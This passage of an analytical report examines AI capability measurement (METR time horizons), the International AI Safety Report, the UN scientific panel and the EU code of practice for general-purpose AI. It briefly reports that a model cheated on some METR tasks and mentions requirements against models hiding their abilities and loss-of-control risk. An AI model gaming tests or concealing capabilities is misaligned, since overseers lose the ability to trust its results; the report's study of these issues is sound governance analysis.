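| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | At the limit of METR's tasks | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is a later estimate from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The one-hour figure is from before early March, when METR corrected an error in its analysis. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, comes from Blockchain News, a trade site.

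From the edition's figures to those for Opus 4.6, AI improved about twofold at an 80% success rate and between five- and sixfold at 50%. Comparing the edition's half hour, measured at 80%, with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, measured at 50%, would wrongly suggest a 24-fold improvement. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) could cause similar confusion because it mentions tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours" without giving a success rate. That description fits the 50% figure, whereas the summary inside the edition uses the 80% figure.

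The finding became outdated quickly, even when horizons are compared at the same success rate. The two-hour figure was out of date before publication, because METR had listed Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 with a 50% horizon that Cotra puts at about five hours. Seventeen days after the edition came out, METR added Opus 4.6 to its list. By May 2026, the 80% horizon was about six times the edition's half-hour figure.

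Bengio and colleagues had reported that the 80% horizon was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of half an hour would have grown to between 50 and 75 minutes by May 2026, depending on whether the count starts in November or August 2025. They expected tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend held, and the horizon reached three hours in the first half of 2026. Part of the jump may be an artefact, because METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026.

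*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily with length. The rise in AI time horizons from under ten minutes to half an hour, which the 2026 edition highlights, therefore took less improvement than it seems to, and the later rise from half an hour to three hours took more.

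The horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift old and new horizons together, so the sixfold growth is better established than the initial figure of half an hour.

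This pace is a serious problem for standards. If a committee designed its tests around half-hour tasks and took ISO's usual 18 to 36 months to publish them, agents would by then be able to handle tasks of 3 to 18 hours, even if horizons doubled only every seven months. A standard could avoid this by fixing the procedure for measuring the horizon and leaving the choice of tasks to a separate list that is updated more often.

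The horizon is also a weaker guide to ordinary work than its unit suggests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs, and points to data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take humans two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. By METR's measure, a model from February could already complete 12-hour tasks half the time.

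METR largely accepts the point. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Bengio and colleagues similarly warned in the 2026 edition that the benchmark leaves out incomplete information and other untidy features of real software work. Their warning has held up better than their number, so a standard-writer who took only the number would have missed the more lasting information.

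The next edition may not be able to update the figure. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

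### What governments have done with the report

Governments have paid for the report, nominated panel members, written forewords and discussed it at summits. The 2026 edition was timed for the AI Impact Summit in India that February, and ministers from the United Kingdom and India introduce it. Australia has republished the 2026 edition and both key updates on a government website. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) names Australia's panel member and the Australian organisations that contributed.

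These are signs of attention, but influence on a rule is harder to show. Drafters may cite a report to support a clause they already planned to include, or use an idea from it without citing it. The best evidence would be a drafting record showing that a specific finding changed a specific clause.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, before the report's first edition appeared, so the report cannot have shaped it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI both date from 2025, so the 2025 edition could have influenced them. The 2026 edition came too late to do so, and describes both as new developments in risk management.

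Findings also reach policy through people who work on both the science and the rules. Several contributors to the report, including Bengio, also helped draft the EU code. When the same expert works on both texts, similar wording does not show which one came first, or whether both reflect what that expert already thought.

The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, did not back the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not on the 2026 list of those that nominated panel members. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. They gave no public reason. They may have objected to the content, or the refusal may have been part of a wider American retreat from international agreements.

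The US government declined to support the report, while China nominated a panel member. The US refusal did little damage to the report's evidence, since American academics stayed on the writing team and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. It is more likely to reduce the report's use by American agencies, which now have less reason to build on it.

### Objections to the scope, the authors and the sources

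Narrowing the report's scope to emerging risks excluded subjects such as bias and privacy, on which regulators already have cases to decide. The Bletchley Declaration, which the governments issued at the 2023 summit, recognised both these broader concerns and frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues respond that the report complements other assessments, including the UN panel's. This division of labour is reasonable if the other assessments are equally thorough, but some subjects can still go uncovered. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio told Transformer that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to entrench monopolies or political power, and the 2026 edition has no section on this.

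The choice of chair is also open to challenge. Bengio has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival, a concern bluntly dismissed by Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A chair with strong views could bias a report through the choice of topics, even if every sentence were accurate. The main protection is the range of people involved. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have together argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to unfold. Hinton, whose fears resemble Bengio's, is also a senior adviser. But advisers do not control the text, and the disclaimer states that contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

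The criticism that the report relies on company data is harder to answer. The figures on prompt injection, for example, come from developers reporting on their own models. A developer can choose which attacks to test and which results to publish, so a fall in the attacks' success rate could reflect better safeguards, easier tests or both. Bengio and colleagues mark company sources with an asterisk, which warns the reader but does not correct for any bias. Their implicit defence is that nobody else has the data. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers cannot build their own to check the results, and companies keep their most capable systems in-house for a time.

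The report also cites preprints, which other researchers have not yet formally reviewed. Waiting for journal publication would reduce the risk of error but make the report less current, and the half-hour finding shows how outdated a result can become in a few months. METR found and corrected an error in its own analysis within weeks, and outsiders have rerun its calculations. Nobody outside the companies can check most of the figures that developers report about their own safeguards in this way.

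## The UN scientific panel and the proposed AI Standards Exchange

The International AI Safety Report has no fixed route into technical standards. In September 2024, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General proposed one for a separate UN assessment of AI. The UN has since set up the panel for that assessment, but little yet connects its findings to the people who write standards.

### Three proposals and what became of them

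*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, contains three interdependent proposals. A scientific panel would survey AI's capabilities and risks every year. Governments would discuss the panel's reports in a policy dialogue twice a year. An "AI standards exchange" would bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society groups and representatives of the panel, so that people who know the evidence would regularly meet those who draft standards.

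The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate the quality of those standards and look for gaps. It would not write standards itself, because the advisory body thought there were already plenty. The body counted 117 AI standards from ISO/IEC, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency) and the engineers' association IEEE by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. But terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions, so two products could each meet a transparency standard and have little in common.

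In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments took up two of the three proposals, agreeing to establish the panel and the dialogue. On standards, they only called on standards bodies to collaborate, according to the text in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*.

In October 2024, at their first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi, ISO, IEC and ITU took up the name and proposed an AI Standards Exchange Database. They launched it in July 2025 with over 700 standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now gives a total of more than 870, including some still under development. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* traces the idea of an exchange to paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact, but those paragraphs do not mention one.

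The database serves part of the exchange's first purpose. A drafter can search it by industry, or by the human activity that an AI system automates, to avoid duplicating an existing standard. But ITU describes a catalogue with news and training courses, without any process for judging whether the evidence supports a listed test method, and it gives the scientific panel no role.

The summits come closer to the debate that the advisory body wanted. More than 300 people from 65 countries attended the second, held in Seoul in December 2025, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). There the three organisations issued a statement with four commitments. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports that one is to bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, meaning how people and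 institutions actually use a system. This responds to the advisory body's complaint that some standards no longer reflected the values behind them. The advisory body had suggested annual summits, but a third does not seem to have taken place in 2026.

| Proposed in 2024 | In place by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports | Panel with an annual report, and briefs when it sees a need |
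| Policy dialogue twice a year, where states would also share AI incidents | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days, with no stated role in sharing incidents |
| Standards exchange that includes panel representatives | Database run by standards bodies, and two summits |

### A panel of forty

The panel's rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. Its remit excludes military uses of AI.

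The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, including two from the United States and two from China. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Governments choose who sits on the panel but have no say over what it writes. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

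Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel's first report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Their objection is stronger about demonstrating independence than about securing it. The resolution requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest both as candidates and after appointment. But it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outsiders have to take the panel's independence largely on trust.

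### What the panel found about governance

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers a much wider range of topics than the International AI Safety Report, including education, agriculture, child safety and human rights. Its governance findings are the most relevant to standards.

The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, codes of ethics, voluntary commitments by developers and technical standards. Companies created most of them, they fit together poorly, and few include any measurement of their real-world effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, such as how many employees took a safety course, which does not show whether a company's products cause less harm. The panel warns that without better measurement, governance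 may become symbolic.

The panel found that hardly anyone has checked whether AI governance instruments work, and it lists their effectiveness among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It did not find that the instruments fail, but the practical result for a standards committee is much the same, since the committee cannot look up which existing requirements reduced harm and copy them.

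The panel is equally critical of the tests themselves. Developers design most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which are independently assessed. Most governments, even in rich countries, also lack the staff to do such assessments.

Two of the panel's points could go almost directly into a standard. The first is that testers should evaluate the deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, rather than the model alone. An AI agent with access to a company's email can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window, so a certificate for the model alone would not cover the agent. The second point concerns human oversight. Many AI rules require it, but the panel finds that nobody has turned it into a measurable requirement.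 An assessor can confirm that a person is assigned to watch a system but has no agreed way to tell whether that person could stop it in time.

The panel also gives language much more attention than it gets in most AI safety research. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A model could pass a safety test in English and still be dangerous in a Tigrinya-speaking clinic, so a test standard would have to state which languages a result covers.

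On other points, the panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is not independent confirmation. The panel cites the 2026 edition as its source for the claims that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that current instruments are fragmented and insufficient. Bengio also helped to lead both reports.

### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Reporters at the launch asked the co-chairs why the panel does not recommend policies. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work very politicised and "pollute" it, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The panel's mandate also rules out prescribing policy.

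Bengio's reason is a good one. The panel's members come from countries that disagree sharply about how to regulate AI, and they can agree that a test is unreliable more easily than they can agree on what a government should do about it. A government that dislikes a recommendation may also attack the evidence behind it.

Still, it is hard to keep assessment separate from recommendation. The panel describes what a "balanced approach" to governance would include, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. Since the panel is itself a UN body, this is at least leaning towards a recommendation. The passage may well be right, but it does not follow from the evidence in the way that the finding about mistranslations in Tigrinya does.

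When a scientific panel doesn't give advice, someone else has to work out the consequences of its findings. In radiation protection, ICRP does this. For AI, the standards exchange, as the advisory body conceived it, might have done a small part of this work by letting the panel's representatives tell standards bodies which of their methods the evidence no longer supports. Without the exchange, each standards committee has to read the panel's report and work out the consequences alone.

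### Three months instead of several years

The advisory body named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, as precedents. It warned against copying them because no existing body was perfectly suited to AI.

The IPCC and IPBES both work slowly and involve governments closely. Volunteer scientists write a long report and revise it through several rounds of comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. IPBES spent three years on its global assessment of biodiversity, published in 2019.

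The UN's AI panel first met in March 2026 and finished about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The speed matters a great deal in this field. The panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a period of m months, with a doubling time of d months, task length grows by a factor of

2^(m/d)

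That is a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in three months, and it would be a factor of 35 to 512 in the three years that IPBES took. If an AI assessment took that long, most of its early evidence would describe systems that nobody used any more by the time it reached readers.

The panel worked quickly, which left less time for review. It describes no round of outside comments in its account of how it prepared the report, and presents wider consultation with external experts as a later step. The references show signs of haste. The bibliography lists the International AI Safety Report twice, under different numbers. More seriously, the panel cites a 2017 paper on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops, to support a statement about the benefits of AI tools in schools. An outside reviewer with a few weeks to check the references would probably have caught this. Such mistakes do not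 undermine the findings on governance, but a committee that wants to base a requirement on one of the panel's claims should read the underlying study first.

The other drawback is political. When governments approve an IPCC summary, they find it harder to dispute the science later because their own delegates accepted each sentence. The panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government or of the UN. Even the panel's members affirm only broad agreement with the report and don't have to endorse every point.

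Government approval, however, also lets delegates remove findings from a summary. In 2014, delegates removed from an IPCC summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept the analysis. A few countries host nearly all the leading AI developers, so delegates would have strong reasons to fight over any sentence about concentration of power or the failings of company tests.

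An assessment can also carry weight without approval. The IAEA, for example, must take ICRP's advice into account. Resolution 79/325 is weaker and only "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's work when they cooperate on building countries' capacity in AI. That includes ITU but not ISO and IEC, which are not UN agencies. Requiring the standards bodies to respond to the panel would take far less time than line-by-line approval, and the panel could keep its three-month schedule.

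The General Assembly could also ask for shorter and more frequent reports. While governments were negotiating the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group produce output every six months. The resolution lets the panel decide how many briefs to write. The panel plans one on governance instruments and how to evaluate them, which would be more useful to people who write standards than another general survey.

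### The IPCC's second job

Besides assessing research, the IPCC writes the methods by which countries calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. Its simplest method is

emissions = activity × emission factor

The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require countries to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. A country that burns 1,000 terajoules of natural gas and uses the IPCC's default factor of 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule reports 56,100 tonnes. Countries with better data can use their own factors or detailed models.

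One number in the rules also comes directly from an IPCC assessment. Countries count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a value from the fifth assessment report, and a newer value applies only once governments agree to adopt it. This keeps reports from different countries comparable, but it means using a figure from 2013.

One organisation can both assess evidence and write standard methods. The IPCC does both, but a separate task force writes its methods for greenhouse gas inventories. The IPCC does not decide how much any country may emit.

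An AI panel could do something similar without becoming prescriptive in Bengio's sense. It could specify, for example, that anyone reporting how often attacks on a model succeed must state the number of attempts, the languages used and the tools available to the model. Governments would still decide what success rate to tolerate. The obstacle is partly legal, because the panel's mandate under resolution 79/325 is to synthesise existing research and does not mention writing methods. It is also practical. The carbon content of natural gas hardly changes, so the IPCC's default factor can be used for decades, whereas a set of attack prompts may be useless within a year. The panel could therefore standardise the reporting format much more safely than the test itself.

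### Geneva and the call for a framework

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states had a place at the meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Under the resolution, the Dialogue is for discussion, and its written product is a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments could therefore debate the panel's findings there but had no procedure for adopting them or passing them to a standards body.

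The panel's report also circulated for only five days before the meeting. The panel had said that most countries lack technical staff, and those countries' delegations can hardly have studied the report in that time.

Agreement would have been difficult even with a better procedure. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, says in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. After the Dialogue, the UN launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its task is to widen access and build trust, not to regulate. Critics objected in an open letter that it has no members from civil society or universities.

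The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a somewhat stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when governments may also reconsider the terms of the panel and the Dialogue.

In a speech at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management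 framework*.

The call is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. At ISO's usual pace, a committee that began work on a new test standard on the day of the speech would finish between May 2028 and November 2029. A framework agreed by November 2027 would therefore have to rely on existing test methods, or state what tests must achieve and leave the methods for later. The first option would require somebody to judge which of the 870 entries in the standards database are sound, which is close to what the advisory body intended the exchange to do.

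## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out what tests of advanced AI must achieve but leaves most of the methods open. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code under the EU's AI Act in about nine months. Five of them also worked on the International AI Safety Report, so any influence of that report on the rules for AI companies should be easiest to find in the code.

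### Why the code came before the standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models by methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It does not list specific tests or define how much risk is too much.

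The EU normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. But the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, and no standards committee was likely to finish within a year. The Act therefore allows providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the code as a bridge to those standards.

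Signing the code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard would, because signing creates no presumption of conformity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

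### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria, including expertise and the absence of financial interests. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with systemic risk.

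About 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, more than two-thirds were academics and individual experts, 21% were from industry and 4% were from model providers. These shares are a poor measure of each group's access to the chairs. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, who were still planning workshops for civil society when they released the third draft, according to the European Commission's announcement at the time.

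An initial consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft, in November 2024, drew 354 and the second, in December, drew 336. After a third draft in March 2025, the Commission published the final code on 10 July. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline and just over three weeks before the duties applied. ISO would have needed at least twice as long, but the faster process gave participants short deadlines, including 19 days to comment on the third draft.

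The contributor list of the International AI Safety Report's January 2025 edition includes these five of the thirteen:

| | Role in the code | Role in the January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical risk mitigation | Chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Co-lead writer |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance risk mitigation | Senior adviser |
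| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Member of the writing group |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency and copyright | Spain's member of the advisory panel |

Bengio, Privitera and Schaake were among the nine people who led the chapter on safety and security. Two others, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, have also published research on AI standards.

### From a list of risks to a decision on release

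The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the chairs expected there to be between 5 and 15 such providers. Each signatory writes a framework explaining how it will manage these risks, then follows the same steps for every new model before releasing it.

Signatories must first identify the risks. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

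A company assessing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon first gathers background evidence, such as literature reviews and incident data, and then tests the model. The tests must have internal validity (accurate results in the test setting) and external validity (results that are a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere), and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. The testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

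Next, the company compares the result with risk tiers it has defined itself. A tier might be defined by the ability to guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The company adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed something or its safeguards may fail. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment.

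Safeguards against misuse must withstand deliberate attack, but companies can choose the techniques. The clauses on model theft are much more specific. Companies must protect unreleased models against attackers including a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code lists measures such as 256-bit encryption, but a company may replace any of them with one that achieves the same objective.

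By the time of release, the company must give the AI Office a report with its evaluation results, its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs, the chance that at least one sample shows it is

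1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

and if it misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the five work better as a check on how the company scored its tests than as a search for hidden problems.

After release, companies must report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

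### Three clauses and their likely origins

An earlier draft of the code cites the International AI Safety Report, but the final chapter does not. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how the chairs selected the systemic risks. They considered, among other things, whether major international frameworks recognised a risk. The draft gives four examples of such frameworks: the interim version of the International AI Safety Report (May 2024) and frameworks from the G7, the OECD and the UN's advisory body on AI.

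| Code, July 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must always assess four named risks | The interim version discusses cyberattacks, biological misuse, manipulation and loss of control | Citation in the second draft, as one of four examples |
| Tests need external validity, and testers must minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities | The January 2025 edition warned that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world | Shared authors, no citation |
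| Signatories recognise the precautionary principle where scientific data do not permit a complete assessment | Governments may have to act on weak evidence (the evidence dilemma) | Resemblance only |

The citation shows that the chairs consulted the interim report, but the report did not determine their list. They also considered whether a provider could assess each risk and whether anyone had shown how to do so. The interim report also discusses bias, and the second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the selected risks, but the final list of four does not.

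The drafters turned the report's warning about tests into a clause on external validity, which requires tests to be a reliable enough guide to real-world behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to meet this requirement in full, so the drafters accepted evidence such as a record of how the test setting differs from real use. Bengio and Privitera may have brought the concern from the report, but it was already common among people who test AI models.

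In the second draft of the code, the chairs cited an article of the EU's founding treaties as the source of the precautionary principle. The treaties had contained the principle long before the report existed.

Later editions of the International AI Safety Report could influence companies more directly. When signatories identify risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives it has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. The AI Office could endorse the report in the same way without amending the code.

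### Can anyone check "state of the art"?

The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art" for evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation and drawing out a model's abilities. This wording means the drafters didn't have to list techniques that would soon be obsolete. If researchers find a better way to expose hidden abilities, companies have to use methods at least as good, even if the code hasn't changed. A major advance in evaluation methods can also oblige a company to update its report on a model already on the market.

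The code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that model providers accept as the best. Providers can therefore decide among themselves what best practice is, but not what the state of the art is, because that also depends on outside research. The glossary does not name anyone who decides where the forefront lies. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises the AI Act for the same omission, and proposes that the wider community of experts establish the state of the art through a continuing process.

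An official can check compliance with some clauses, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, by comparing dates. Checking whether a method is state of the art takes more judgement, but companies must be able to justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks. The office also receives reports from several companies and can compare them. If one company retrains its model to expose hidden abilities and a competitor only varies the wording of its prompts, the office can ask the competitor to justify doing less.

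This comparison fails when every company has the same weakness. The AI Office would then need outside research, or staff who can run better tests, to show that the whole industry falls short. The phrase therefore helps the AI Office identify a company that lags behind the others, but does little to help it judge whether the leading methods are good enough.

The drafters left companies even more discretion over acceptable risk. The second draft would have placed risk tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The final text omits this clause. Two companies can now set different limits for the same capability and both comply, if they justify their choices. Under the code, an AI company proposes its own limit and judges whether its product exceeds it, whereas in radiation protection, ICRP recommends a limit and governments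 impose it on employers.

There is a case for letting companies set their own risk tiers. Regulators lack the evidence to set a numerical threshold for most of these risks, and a badly chosen one could stay in force for years. Companies can adjust their tiers as they learn more. But they lose money when they hold back a model, so this approach depends heavily on how critically the AI Office reads their justifications.

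### Who can revise it

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. They must also update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, is no riskier than a model already assessed, or will be followed by a more capable one in less than a month.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office may "encourage and facilitate" updates to the code, but according to the third draft, signatories would have to sign them. A company that dislikes an update can decline, though it might then have to prove compliance in another way. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs asked the Commission for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. A review two years after publication would fall in July 2027. At the doubling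 times that the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold over those two years.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel, which is separate from the UN's, advises the AI Office on test methods and on which models carry systemic risk. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it may investigate the model or classify it as having systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold.

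Signatories must consider relevant information the panel gives them when they identify risks, so the panel can influence companies without issuing an alert. This is the fastest formal route from new evidence to company practice in the EU's system, but it affects only which risks companies look for. The panel cannot amend the code or set a level of acceptable risk.

### What the drafters took out

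The second draft contained 19 commitments on systemic risk, the third had 16 and the final code has 10. Much of the reduction came from merging clauses, but the drafters also removed some content.

The third draft dropped the key performance indicators, some numerical and some qualitative, that the second draft had attached to some of its measures to track compliance. Dropping the indicators on frameworks, at least, removed little of substance. One of them was the percentage of commitments for which a company had described a procedure, and a company could have met its 100% target with paperwork alone. The loss of the comparable scale for risk tiers was more serious, because the scale would have let outsiders see which companies tolerated more risk.

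The second draft of the code had a separate commitment on whistleblower protection. The final code lists it among the signs of a "healthy risk culture". The chairs described whistleblower protection as a gap in existing law and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission has since launched one, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

Civil society groups objected most strongly to the third draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups, warned that the requirements were moving away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. WITNESS's *EU AI Act* (2025) raised similar concerns. One of the chairs' criteria for selecting risks was that a provider must be able to assess them, which suggests a possible reply. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants, for example,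 depends partly on how an employer uses it. The final code still requires companies to consider discrimination and privacy when they look for further systemic risks, but each company decides whether its model poses such a risk.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, saw value in a shared standard but thought the draft largely repeated what companies already did. It expected the code to do more to help companies comply than to improve safety. Many clauses do largely repeat existing practices, but companies could previously abandon those practices at will, and now they have to follow them or explain to a regulator why they don't.

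It is hard to establish how far lobbying caused these changes. The chairs presented the third draft as a simplification, and the drafts do not show which submissions led to which changes. Fewer targets and more discretion suited the companies, which also had their own workshops with the chairs.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

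Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Almost any specific method goes beyond a law as general as Article 55, so the objection needs to identify a particular requirement, and external testing is probably the best example. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", whereas the code makes external testing the default. The exceptions are wide, however, and although Meta is still bound by the Act without signing, it can comply in another way.

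Another objection, which the chairs share, is that the rules could apply to too many companies. The chairs drafted demanding rules for a handful of the most advanced developers, but hundreds of models may exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. In the meantime, the code lets a company skip parts of the process for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

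### The first months of enforcement

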